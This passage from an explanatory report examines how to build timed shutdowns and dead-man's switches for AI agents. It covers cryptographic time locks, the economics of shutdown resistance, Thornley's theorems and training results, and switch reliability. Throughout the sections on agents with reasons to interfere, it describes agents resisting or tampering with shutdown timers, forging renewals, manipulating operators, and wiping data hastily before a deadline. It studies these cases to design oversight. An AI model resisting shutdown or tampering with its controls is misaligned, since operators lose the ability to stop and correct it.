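Restarts are harder because the stop may have been a mistake. In the earlier example of randomly lost renewals, a 150-minute timeout had a 1.6 percent chance of stopping the agent prematurely during the week. A 48-hour wait before every restart would delay the job by about 46 minutes on average. With a 90-minute timeout, the chance was 82 percent and the average delay would be at least 39 hours. A hospital that locks restarts therefore needs a longer timeout or a better connection. It could also let a stopped agent resume reading after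 an hour but make it wait the full 48 hours before changing any records.

The hospital will want an override in case the lock endangers patients, but an override that one director can use by phone has the same weakness as Hall's secret combination. A fallback that doesn't require opening the lock, such as going back to the old database, is safer. The lock also has to be outside the control of the person it restrains. If the waiting period is a setting on a server that the manager administers, the manager can edit it, so the data center or another outside party should hold the lock.

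Published work on AI agents up to late 2026 contains little about waiting periods of this kind. The closest designs restrict changes in other ways. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission an expiry time, which an agent can shorten but not extend when it passes the permission to a helper. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, critical policy changes require a biometric check of the person in charge, and an agent that this person has frozen stays frozen after a restart. A biometric check shows who approved a change, but a manager under pressure can still approve one immediately. Time locks solved this problem for bankers.

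Blycha and colleagues propose a legal framework in which an agent keeps its authority until any notice period in the contract has run. This delay makes sense for a business that needs time to replace the agent's work. However, an agent can also lose its authority for copying itself without registration, and a notice period in that case would give the copies time to spread.

### Puzzles that take time to solve

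If a time lock uses a clock, anyone who can set the clock forward can open the lock early. The license software described earlier would not catch this, because it looks for clocks that have gone backwards. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed a lock that has no clock and opens only after a long calculation.

"Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto" first rejects a simpler method, in which the sender encrypts a message with a short key, throws the key away and lets the recipient try every possible key. A thousand computers could divide the keys among them and finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky solver might find the key almost immediately.

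One time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. The maker picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n. The solver squares a starting number, divides the result by n and keeps the remainder, then repeats this with the remainder for a fixed number of steps. The solver uses the last remainder to unlock the message.

As a small example, let p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings modulo 253 give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. (The third number is 3 because 16² is 256, which is 253 + 3.) If the secret is 42, the maker publishes 42 + 71 = 113. Anyone who does the ten squarings can subtract 71 from 113 to recover the secret.

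The maker has a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1024, because each squaring doubles the exponent and 2^10 is 1,024. When the powers of 2 are divided by 253, their remainders repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220 steps, so the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 220, which is 144. The maker then computes 2^144 and also gets 71. This saves almost no work with such small numbers, but making a puzzle longer adds squarings for the solver and hardly any work for the maker.

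Finding the shortcut requires the primes p and q. A small number like 253 is easy to factor, but nobody has a practical way to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on an ordinary computer. The puzzle's maker must also destroy both primes afterward, because anyone who has them can open the puzzle at any time.

Extra processors help very little because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one. Several processors can share the work within a single squaring, but only to a small extent.

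The hospital could lock the password for changing the expiry date in a puzzle, so that nobody could use the password until a computer had worked on the puzzle for roughly 48 hours. The wait begins only when somebody starts computing, so the puzzle doesn't open at a set time. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best suited to delays of less than a month, and recommended trusted agents wherever the timing had to be precise. The hospital would also need a new password and puzzle after each use, since a solved puzzle no longer delays anyone.

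### The 35-year puzzle

Rivest tested the idea over a much longer period with LCS35, a puzzle designed to take 35 years to solve. In April 1999, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) marked the 35th anniversary of its Laboratory for Computer Science by sealing a time capsule, to be opened when somebody solved the puzzle. In the program that generated LCS35, Rivest (1999) assumed that a computer could initially do 3,000 squarings per second, and that this speed would grow by about 22 percent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 percent a year after that. Over 35 years, this came to 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. With the shortcut, the maker needed only about 2,100.

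Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on April 15, 2019, after running free software on an ordinary desktop processor for three years and three months. According to Rivest's *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a second team finished on May 10 after two months, using a new squaring method on a programmable chip.

Under the 1999 forecast, a solver who started immediately and kept buying faster computers would have been less than a quarter of the way through the puzzle by 2019. The program's assumptions imply about 75,000 squarings per second in that year. Fabrot's computer averaged about 780,000, ten times as many, and the programmable chip about 15 million, 200 times as many.

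Rivest told the audience that the forecast was within a factor of two, because the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. This assessment is generous, since the eventual winners weren't working on the puzzle for most of those years. The mathematics held up, because nobody found a shortcut around the 80 trillion squarings. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than expected.

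Part of the error may have come from the starting speed, which Rivest estimated using Java, a programming language not known for fast arithmetic. Fabrot used the GMP library, and in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (2019) he asked its other users how fast it would have run on the best consumer computers of 1999. If the answer was much more than 3,000 squarings per second, the forecast was wrong from the start.

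Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, argue that ordinary time-lock puzzles are really "step-lock" puzzles, because they fix the number of steps but not the time each step takes. Their alternative ties the puzzle to one particular chip, whose tiny manufacturing differences determine its output for any input. The maker gives the chip a random input and locks the message with the output. The solver has to try possible inputs on the same chip, one at a time, so faster computers elsewhere don't help. In the longest test, a puzzle that took about two minutes to make took seven days and four hours to solve. The number of inputs tried was within 1.5 percent of the prediction, though they ran this test only once.

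The design requires a sealed case that keeps the solver from speeding up the chip, and a chip whose answers machine learning can't predict. Sayadi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to build such a chip. If the chip breaks, nobody can open the lock.

### Proving that time has passed

A verifiable delay function (VDF) uses the same kind of slow calculation as a time-lock puzzle, but to produce a result and a short proof that anyone can check quickly, rather than to hide a message. In *Verifiable Delay Functions*, Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2018) contrast VDFs with time-lock puzzles, which have a secret shortcut and don't let outsiders check the answer. Wesolowski (2018) showed in *Efficient verifiable delay functions* how to set up a VDF so that nobody, including the person who runs the setup, knows a shortcut. Chia, a cryptocurrency network, uses a VDF of this type,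 according to *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026).

*Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026) reports that computing a million steps took about seven seconds on an Apple computer, while checking the proof took 12 milliseconds. The paper also points out that a proof doesn't show when someone did the work, so a manager could compute it months ahead and produce it when needed. To prevent this, as with signed time messages, the switch sends a fresh random number that the manager has to use in the calculation.

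A time lock could give a waiting period to a device without a trustworthy clock. At the tested speed, 48 hours of work is about 25 billion steps, but an attacker with a machine ten times as fast would finish in less than five hours. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes a factor of ten as a reasonable allowance for special hardware. To make that attacker wait 48 hours, the hospital would have to require 250 billion steps, which would take its own computer 20 days. Ten may also be too low, since the programmable chip that solved LCS35 was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor.

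A VDF proof shows that at least a certain amount of time has passed, if the assumption about computing speed is right. It doesn't show the maximum time that could have passed, because the person computing it can start late or pause. It therefore suits a waiting period but not an expiry date. If a chip stopped only when it received proof that its time was up, its owner could keep it running by not computing the proof.

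*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use VDFs to measure an AI chip's activity. The method sends the chip random puzzles and times its answers, since slow answers may mean the chip is busy with something else. It is meant as a rough indicator for future monitoring and does not lock or stop anything.

### Keys released on schedule

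Timed encryption can also rely on people instead of calculation. In a scheme from the same 1996 paper, several independent servers each publish a new secret number every hour. The hospital splits a key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. It locks each share with the number that a different server will publish at nine on Monday. When the servers publish, anyone holding the locked shares can rebuild the key and read the message.

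The servers don't have to store anything for the hospital. In one version, they publish a separate locking key for each future hour, so the hospital can lock the shares without contacting them. Two servers can disappear without causing a lockout, and two can leak their numbers early without revealing the message. As with licenses that need several signatures, a higher threshold protects better against leaks but makes lockouts more likely.

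Each method relies on something different.

| Method | Relies on | Opens early if | Never opens if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock in the lock | A clock that nobody can alter | Someone sets it forward | It stops |
| Time-lock puzzle | A limit on computing speed | Someone has faster hardware or the secret primes | Nobody does the calculation |
| Puzzle tied to a chip | One chip and its sealed case | Someone copies the chip or speeds it up | The chip breaks |
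| VDF proof | A limit on computing speed and a fresh random number | Someone has faster hardware | Nobody does the calculation |
| Five servers, three needed | Honest servers with correct clocks | Three leak their numbers | Three disappear |

For a 48-hour wait, the hospital would probably do best with an ordinary clock at the data center, or with the servers if it doesn't trust the data center. Calculation is more useful when the hospital can trust nobody, but it then has to guess how fast an attacker's computer is. An unexpectedly fast way to factor large numbers would also let an attacker open a 1996-type puzzle early.

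### Delayed release is not expiry

All these methods delay the release of information. A deadline for an AI model requires the opposite, because the weights should be usable now but not after the deadline. Encryption can't provide that by itself. Decryption is a fixed calculation, so the same file and key will give the same result next year as today. Someone who has already decrypted the weights no longer needs the key and can copy them without limit.

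Rivest and colleagues designed the server scheme so that anyone can work out all of a server's earlier numbers from its latest one. This helps people open old messages, and it keeps each key available after its release time.

Enforcing a deadline for running a model therefore requires a device or service that can withhold something the user needs. In the simplest arrangement, the model's developer keeps the weights on its own servers, answers the hospital's requests until nine on the second Monday, and refuses any later ones. The hospital never has the weights, so it cannot copy them.

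If the weights have to be on the hospital's premises, a protected chip could hold the key and decrypt the weights only inside the chip. It would erase the key on a set date or when renewals stopped. These are again a scheduled expiry and a dead-man's switch, with the same weaknesses. An owner who extracts the decrypted weights even once before the deadline can run them on other hardware afterwards.

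*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes something similar called model locking. AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could use them outside an approved environment until an oversight body granted the key. The body could require several parties to jointly approve the release. This controls when a model first becomes available, but if the body gives the key to the model's owner, it can't take it back. To be able to end the model's use later, the body would have to give the key only to devices that erase it on schedule.

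## AI systems with reasons to interfere

Chip owners and inattentive drivers have obvious reasons to defeat a timer. An AI system may also have a reason if it pursues a goal and could achieve more of that goal by running longer. People disagree about how many systems fit this description, but the incentive is easy to calculate for one that does.

### What more time is worth

Suppose an agent gains one unit of whatever it pursues each day and has to stop after day 30, but can give up 5 units to run through day 60. The extra 30 days would bring it 30 units, a net gain of 25.

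An impatient agent might seem safer. Engineers often train agents with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the value of a reward for every day of delay. With a daily factor of 0.9, a unit tomorrow counts as 0.9 of a unit today, and a unit in 30 days as about 0.04. On day d, the extra 30 days are then worth

0.9^(31−d) × (1 − 0.9^30) / (1 − 0.9).

| Day | Value of the extra 30 days | Does the agent pay 5 units? |
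|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | No |
| 20 | 3.0 | No |
| 24 | 4.6 | No |
| 25 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 29 | 7.8 | Yes |

Impatience therefore doesn't stop the agent from seeking an extension once the deadline is near. An operator who watched this agent for three weeks would see no interest in an extension and might wrongly conclude that the agent was safe. An agent that plans ahead could even decide on day 0 to accept a loss on day 30 in exchange for an extension, because a loss that far off counts as only 0.21 units.

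A much more impatient agent would leave the deadline alone. With a discount factor of 0.8, even an unlimited extension is worth at most 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 units, less than the 5 units the agent would lose by interfering. But a result ten days away would count for about a tenth of its value, so the agent would neglect most work that takes more than a few days to produce results. Even this agent would interfere if doing so lost it only 1 unit.

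A deadline can also cause trouble when the agent cannot extend it. Suppose the hospital's agent scores 10 for finishing the move to the new database, which ends with wiping the old one, but loses 20 if the wipe destroys records it failed to copy. There is a one in ten chance that some are missing, and finding and copying them takes two days. With a week left, the agent checks first and scores 10. With one day left, it wipes the old database without checking, because that scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, while stopping unfinished scores nothing.

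### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets out more generally when an agent will interfere. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A timer is in effect a button that a clock presses. In this work, an agent's preferences describe how it chooses and don't imply that it has feelings.

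Thornley proves three theorems. All three assume that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that its preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Two of the theorems also assume that its preferences are complete, which means that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

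The first theorem says that an agent that prefers running on to being off will try to prevent the button press, while one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. It doesn't need completeness, but it does need four further assumptions:

- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
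- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

The second theorem shows how rarely an agent will be neutral about the button. If a complete agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers up to five facts and prefers more to fewer, in both short and long runs. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be neutral about at most six. In at least 30, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

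One might hope that the effort of tampering would put the agent off. The third theorem, which uses completeness and assumes that the agent cares only about its progress at each step and when the stop comes, shows that patience works against this. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts on day 2 than 50 on day 1, and gains nothing from an extra day without discoveries. If it faces a shutdown after day 1, it will give up the 50 facts and spend the day preventing the shutdown, so that it can discover 101 the next day. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. (Some agents would instead pay to bring the shutdown forward.)

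The main difficulty for a timed shutdown is that the patience an agent needs to do a month's work also makes it willing to give something up for another month. Thornley considers impatient agents promising, provided that tampering always loses them more than they would sacrifice for the extra time. In the 30-day example, a loss of 5 units was enough to deter tampering at a discount factor of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

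Training an agent to dislike tampering would violate the fourth assumption of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it when it has an unusually large amount to gain.

### Does a timer count as a request?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the first theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone asks it to stop. A dog, for example, may want to eat something foul and still drop it on command. The request also suggests to the agent that its operators foresee harm, so an agent that cares about avoiding harm, or about what its operators want, may then prefer to stop.

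This argument applies only partly to timers. The hospital chose the date before the job began, so when its credentials expire at nine on the second Monday, the agent learns nothing new about its own behavior. An agent that respects the hospital's wishes would still stop, since the date expresses them, but one that only weighs evidence of harm has no new reason to. Thorstad is also concerned with stops that would prevent an existential catastrophe, and many goals would give an agent reason to avoid such a catastrophe. The hospital's timer has to work in an ordinary week, when there is no catastrophe to prevent.

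In some experiments, leading models have interfered with their own shutdown, though Thorstad points out that no serious harm was at stake and that clearer instructions could remove the behavior.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Since the second and third theorems require complete preferences, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with incomplete ones. Such an agent prefers a 30-day run in which it achieves more to one in which it achieves less. It has no preference between a 30-day run and a 60-day run, however good either becomes, and picks at random if it has to choose. Trainers can encourage this by reducing the reward each time the agent picks a length it has picked before.

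In practice, most actions leave some chance that the agent will run for any given length of time before shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up anything to change their odds, just as someone with no favorite among five ice cream flavors wouldn't bribe the server to rig the wheel that picks one. An agent with no preference between run lengths would therefore never give up anything to make a longer run more likely. In one example, an agent that makes paperclips can resist an early shutdown by giving up one paperclip, and the argument implies that it won't.

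| Choice | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Chance of a late stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its average payoff resists shutdown. An agent that has preferences only between outcomes of equal length compares its options separately for early and late shutdown. It finds that allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so it doesn't resist.

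The same comparison gives the agent a reason not to interfere with the 30-day deadline. If it spends 5 units trying to defeat the timer, it ends with 25 instead of 30 if it stops on day 30, and with 55 instead of 60 if it reaches day 60, so it does worse either way. But this holds only if the agent thinks both lengths are possible whatever it does. If it were certain that the timer would work when left alone and that spending the units would defeat it, it would be choosing between two lengths and might spend them half the time. Thornley answers that competent agents are never completely certain of such things. A one-in-a-million chance that the timer fails would be enough, because the agent ignores how likely each length is.

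An agent that ignores the odds of being shut down at each date can choose a bad plan when its deadline is fixed. Suppose shutdown at day 30 is almost certain, but the agent gives 30-day and 60-day runs equal weight. One plan yields 30 units by day 30 and 60 by day 60, and another yields nothing by day 30 and 100 by day 60. The agent picks the second, because 0 + 100 is more than 30 + 60, and will almost certainly be shut down with nothing. Trainers could prevent this by giving nearly all the weight to 30-day runs, but an agent that gets a different deadline with every job would have to learn to set the weights based on the deadline it is given.

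Thornley also acknowledges that such agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can either earn $1 honestly and almost certainly go on to earn another $100, or steal $2 and almost certainly be shut down before it can earn the $100. The honest choice earns about $100 on average and the theft about $3. The agent still steals, because theft earns more whether the agent is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it. This is a fair reply when the damage is $2, but a weaker one when the agent has wiped a database.

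The agent may also arrange its resistance to shutdown in advance. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a longer run would be profitable. Before the toss, the agent may build a robot that blocks shutdown only if a longer run would be profitable. A larger share of its long runs would then be profitable, and the agent judges a plan partly by how well its long runs turn out on average. After the toss, it would have no reason to spend resources on the robot. Thornley expects this to be rare because such commitments use up resources, but they might use few for an agent like the hospital's, which can start helpers.

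Thorstad objects that this approach sacrifices too much performance. If pressing a button gives an agent more time to collect coins, it should often press the button, but an agent with equal-length preferences will do so only at random, however many coins it misses. This is a real loss in a game, but it is close to the intended behavior for a timed shutdown, because the hospital should decide whether the job deserves another week. The loss matters if the agent doesn't ask for more time when the hospital would have granted it.

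### What the tests found

Thornley and coauthors reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that the training method worked on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to larger grid agents and to language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the language-model results, and reran those experiments with larger models.

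In October 2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported new results for four language models. In each test question, a model could accept a lower score at both possible shutdown times in return for a better chance of the later one. For example, a model writing a legal summary would score 3 if stopped early and 9 if stopped late, with a 35 percent chance of the late stop. If it accepted lower scores of 1 and 7, that chance would rise to 75 percent and its average score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A second test used questions where accepting lower scores raised the average only slightly.

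| Model | Paid, after ordinary training | Paid, after equal-length training | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, equal-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, and the models still chose the better work almost every time when the length was the same. Added randomness alone would push the figures toward 50 percent, so it can't explain why two of the models fell below that in the second test. But in the main test, each model still gave something up for more time in about two thirds of its answers or more, and under the theory it should never do so. The models were only choosing between written options, and an agent partway through a real task might behave differently.

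### Goals that end with the deadline

A developer could change the goal instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would give a shutdown instruction priority over any amount of progress on the task, but acknowledges that this priority is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* mentions a 2022 proposal by Dalrymple for goals with a time limit. If only units gained by day 30 count, the extension is worth nothing to the agent, so it has no reason to give anything up for it.

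A goal with a date attached does not reduce the agent's rush before the deadline, and it depends on what the agent believes the date to be. Goldstein and Robinson write in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* that such goals may make an agent less likely to take extreme actions, but that an agent unsure of the time might still take them. If the goal refers to a clock's reading instead of the true date, the agent could also gain by setting the clock back.

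### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. The developers put the shutdown button behind a barrier, such as a safe with a cryptographic lock, and offer access in return for useful work. If the agent learns to get past the barrier, it uses that ability to shut itself down.

An agent like this has no reason to extend a deadline, but it may want to bring it forward. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an earlier design of this kind would shut down immediately if it could. A dead-man's switch makes this kind of premature trigger easy to cause, because the agent only has to block its own renewals.

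The agent could also get people to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson don't find this very worrying, because a successful manipulation ends with the agent switched off. That seems too optimistic, because the manipulation itself could do harm. For example, the agent could quickly make the operations desk stop renewing by deleting some patients' records. Goldstein and Robinson do treat the lost work as a drawback, and suggest using such agents mainly to test a development process before building agents with other goals, but then the agents in actual use would lack the tripwire.

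A scheduled shutdown weakens the incentive for an agent that works in exchange for being shut down. If the agent will stop at a set time anyway, it has little reason to do the work unless finishing early brings an earlier shutdown. But offering an earlier shutdown for finishing early rewards careless work.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an agent shutdown as its primary goal and a useful task as a secondary goal, to pursue if shutdown is out of reach. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with a simple shutdown button just outside the inner one. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the developers should also let the agent get out of it. For example, if they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set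 up a website that shuts the agent down when it visits.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would then never create a dangerous system, but it requires four strong assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with abilities between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system escapes at once and presses the button.
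- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, because developers whose agent keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent, much as Ethereum's developers kept postponing their difficulty bomb. Each time they strengthen the sandbox, an agent needs greater abilities to trigger the valve.

Conitzer also worries that the agent would waste time trying to escape, though good design could make it give up after a short attempt. A valve that first opens after years could do more damage, because people may depend on the agent by then. Conitzer therefore suggests barriers that an agent gets past either immediately or never.

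The valve also can't use a visit to a website as its test for a dangerous ability if the hospital's agent needs the internet for its job. The agent could visit the site and stop before copying any records.

### Should the system know its deadline?

If a known deadline causes interference and haste, the hospital could keep the date secret or choose it at random. Suppose that each night the switch stops the agent with a probability of one in 30, so that runs last 30 days on average. The agent then has no fixed last day to prepare for. For the impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.9, carrying on without interfering is always worth about 6.7 units, and disabling the switch for good would raise that to 9. The agent never disables the switch, because it would give up 5 units to gain 2.3. With a fixed deadline, disabling the switch on day 30 would gain it the full 9.

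The random stop also removes the agent's reason to wipe the old database without waiting for the check. The check takes two days, and the chance of being stopped in that time is about 7 percent. The agent therefore waits, because waiting is worth about 9.3 points and wiping at once is worth 7.

A patient agent, however, would gain about 35 extra units from a guarantee of 60 more days, so it would have reason to interfere on the first evening. Random shutdown also disrupts work, since a 20-day job would have a 47 percent chance of being stopped before it was finished, whereas a 30-day deadline leaves ten days to spare. The hospital could limit the randomness to a window, such as days 28 to 32, but the incentive to interfere that a fixed deadline creates would return as the window closed.

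| Stopping time | Effect on interference | Cost to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and disclosed | The agent can prepare, and the incentive grows as the date approaches if it is impatient | Planning is easy, but the agent may rush at the end |
| Fixed and undisclosed | The agent has to guess the date | The agent can't plan a handover |
| Random, with known odds | An impatient agent may never find it worthwhile | Long jobs often stop unfinished |

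Hiding the shutdown date from the agent is the hospital's weakest option. The agent may work out the date anyway, because credentials often include a readable expiry date and logs of earlier jobs may show that they all ended after a week. If it can't find the date, it may rush from the start in case it is shut down the next day. The shutdown may also leave doctors with half-copied records, which an agent that knew its deadline could have avoided.

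The hospital can withhold the shutdown date without lying, but telling the agent that it has 60 days when it has 30 is dishonest. Thornley discusses the related idea of convincing an agent that shutdown is impossible, and warns that false beliefs may be hard to instill, that the agent may see through them, and that they may distort its other beliefs. An agent that catches the hospital lying about a deadline would also have less reason to believe later messages, even a true promise to restart it on Tuesday.

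For a job like the hospital's, a disclosed deadline is probably best, with a separate safeguard against haste. One such safeguard is to require a person to approve the final wipe, whenever the agent proposes it. A ban on deletions during the last day would only move the rush to the day before. Random stops suit agents that handle many short, separate tasks, because little is lost if one task ends early.

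### Keeping the timer out of reach

None of these training methods is reliable enough to let an agent control its own timer. It is safer to make interference difficult or impossible, whatever the agent prefers. If the agent can administer the server that runs the timer, it might delay shutdown by a month with a single command. If it would have to break into another organization's system, the effort and risk could outweigh anything it stands to gain. Making interference difficult also supports Thornley's proposal, which depends on the agent having to give something up to resist shutdown.

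An agent such as the hospital's should therefore not be able to set the clock that the switch reads, sign a renewal, or change the program that revokes its credentials and ends its process. The same restrictions should cover its helpers and any account whose password it can read. Protecting only one part of the mechanism isn't enough, because an agent that can't set the clock can still forge renewals if somebody has left the signing key on its server.

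An agent can also interfere indirectly. If it writes software for the hospital, it might be asked to update the shutdown switch, and a busy engineer might accept the change without reading it. It can influence the people at the operations desk too, especially if they decide whether to renew from its own progress reports. They need records that the agent can't edit, and someone other than the agent should write and review any change to the switch.

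The hospital can check the separation before the job starts by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change each part of the mechanism. It should repeat the check whenever the agent gets a new permission, since access to a backup system or scheduling tool may include access to the server with the timer on it.

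## Calculating premature and missed triggers

A timer can break even if an agent can't reach it. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries and chemical plants estimate how often that happens, and how much a second timer or a yearly test would help. Their methods suit the hardware of a dead-man's switch, but they are less suited to its software and hardly apply to an agent that is trying to keep running.

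### Faults that show and faults that hide

Suppose the hospital uses the same switch for years to guard a series of agents. If the switch's power supply fails, the switch stops validating the current agent's credentials and the agent shuts down. Everyone notices this premature trigger. If the part that revokes credentials breaks instead, the agent keeps running, and nobody learns of the fault until the operations desk withdraws its approval and the agent doesn't stop.

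HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses "safe failure" for a fault that causes a needless stop and "dangerous failure" for one that prevents a necessary stop. The word "safe" suits chemical plants better than AI systems, where a needless shutdown could leave a patient database half-copied.

In *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, Brissaud and Oliveira (2015) distinguish three kinds of dangerous failure: those the equipment soon detects by checking itself and reports with an alarm, those only a periodic test will find, and those the test misses and only a real emergency reveals.

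### The average chance of a missed trigger

Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults occur, and T the time between tests. If the switch works at the start, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

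probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2.

If a switch develops hidden faults at a rate of one per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), the average chance that it fails when needed is 0.44 percent. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average rises to about 4.3 percent, and the chance that it no longer works reaches 8.4 percent by the end of the tenth year. With yearly tests, an operator with 1,000 switches, each needed once in ten years, would expect a missed trigger about every 2.3 years.

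The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that repairs leave the switch as good as new. It also needs a value for λ, which the hospital can't learn from its own switch. At one fault per million hours, yearly tests would take more than a century on average to find a fault. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a component with twice that fault rate would typically pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. Ten clean tests in a row are therefore poor evidence that the switch is reliable, and they don't justify ending the tests.

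A switch fails if any of its parts is broken, so their failure probabilities add up. If the timer and the stopping action each have a 0.44 percent chance of being broken, the switch has a 0.88 percent chance of failing. Adding a second timer would reduce that only to about 0.46 percent, because both timers would still rely on the same stopping action.

### A second channel

The hospital could instead duplicate the whole chain, from the signature check to the stopping action, so that there are two complete channels and either can stop the agent. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)². The average over the test interval is (λT)² / 3, or 0.0026 percent in the example.

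Squaring the single-channel average would give 0.0019 percent, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same point, late in the interval. Brissaud and Oliveira warn against this shortcut. The correct method is to combine the probabilities at each moment and then take the average.

Whether the channels fail independently matters much more than that correction. Suppose 5 percent of hidden faults disable both channels at once, for example because the same technician set both up wrongly. These common-cause failures behave like a single extra channel with a fault rate of 0.05λ. They contribute 0.05 × λT / 2, or 0.022 percent, to the probability of a missed trigger, nearly ten times as much as independent faults. The second channel then makes a missed trigger about 18 times less likely, rather than 171 times. A third channel of the same design would remove almost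 all of the independent contribution but would not reduce the 0.022 percent from common-cause failures.

Nobody knows the 5 percent figure precisely. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a scoring method by Humphreys that grades a design from A (worst) to E in eight categories. A design graded A in every category gets a shared fraction of 30 percent, and one graded E in every category gets 0.1 percent. Over that range, the chance that both of the hospital's channels are broken runs from 0.003 to 0.13 percent, so the result depends largely on the grades the assessor chooses. The shared fraction for the Salem breakers was 19 percent.

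Repairs can also undo the benefit. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand with the same fault rate, engineers disconnect both channels for a month-long repair. This adds 0.146 percent, more than 50 times the contribution of hidden independent faults. Leaving the good channel connected cuts the addition to about 0.0007 percent. (Their slides give 0.0037 percent, but the calculation omits a factor from their derivation.) The hospital could also remove this exposure completely by pausing the agent until the repair is finished.

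### Premature triggers and voting

If either of two channels can stop the agent, missed triggers are rarer than with one channel, but premature triggers are nearly twice as common. Requiring both channels to agree nearly eliminates premature triggers but makes missed triggers almost twice as likely as with one channel. Many industrial systems use three channels and act when any two agree.

The table compares the options, assuming yearly tests and, in each channel, one hidden fault per million hours and ten faults per million hours that make the channel call for a stop. It also assumes that engineers repair a channel within 24 hours after it calls for a stop, and that 5 percent of faults of each kind affect all the channels.

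| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trigger | Average time between premature triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.44% | 11 years |
| Two, either can stop the agent | 0.024% | 6 years |
| Two, both must agree | 0.85% | 230 years |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.029% | 220 years |

Two-out-of-three voting gives almost the best result in both columns, but it needs a third channel and a device to count the votes. If the hospital has only one such device, the calculation should also include faults in it. Fuller formulas, such as those in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), add terms for repair time and for faults that self-checks detect.

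The 220-year figure also depends on an alarm that sounds when the channels disagree. If one of the three channels wrongly signals a stop, the other two override it and the agent keeps running, so the fault is easy to miss. A false signal from either of the other channels will then stop the agent. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that the usual formulas assume somebody learns of the first fault, for example from such an alarm. If the hospital's engineers found these faults only at the yearly test, the average time between premature triggers would fall to about 44 years.

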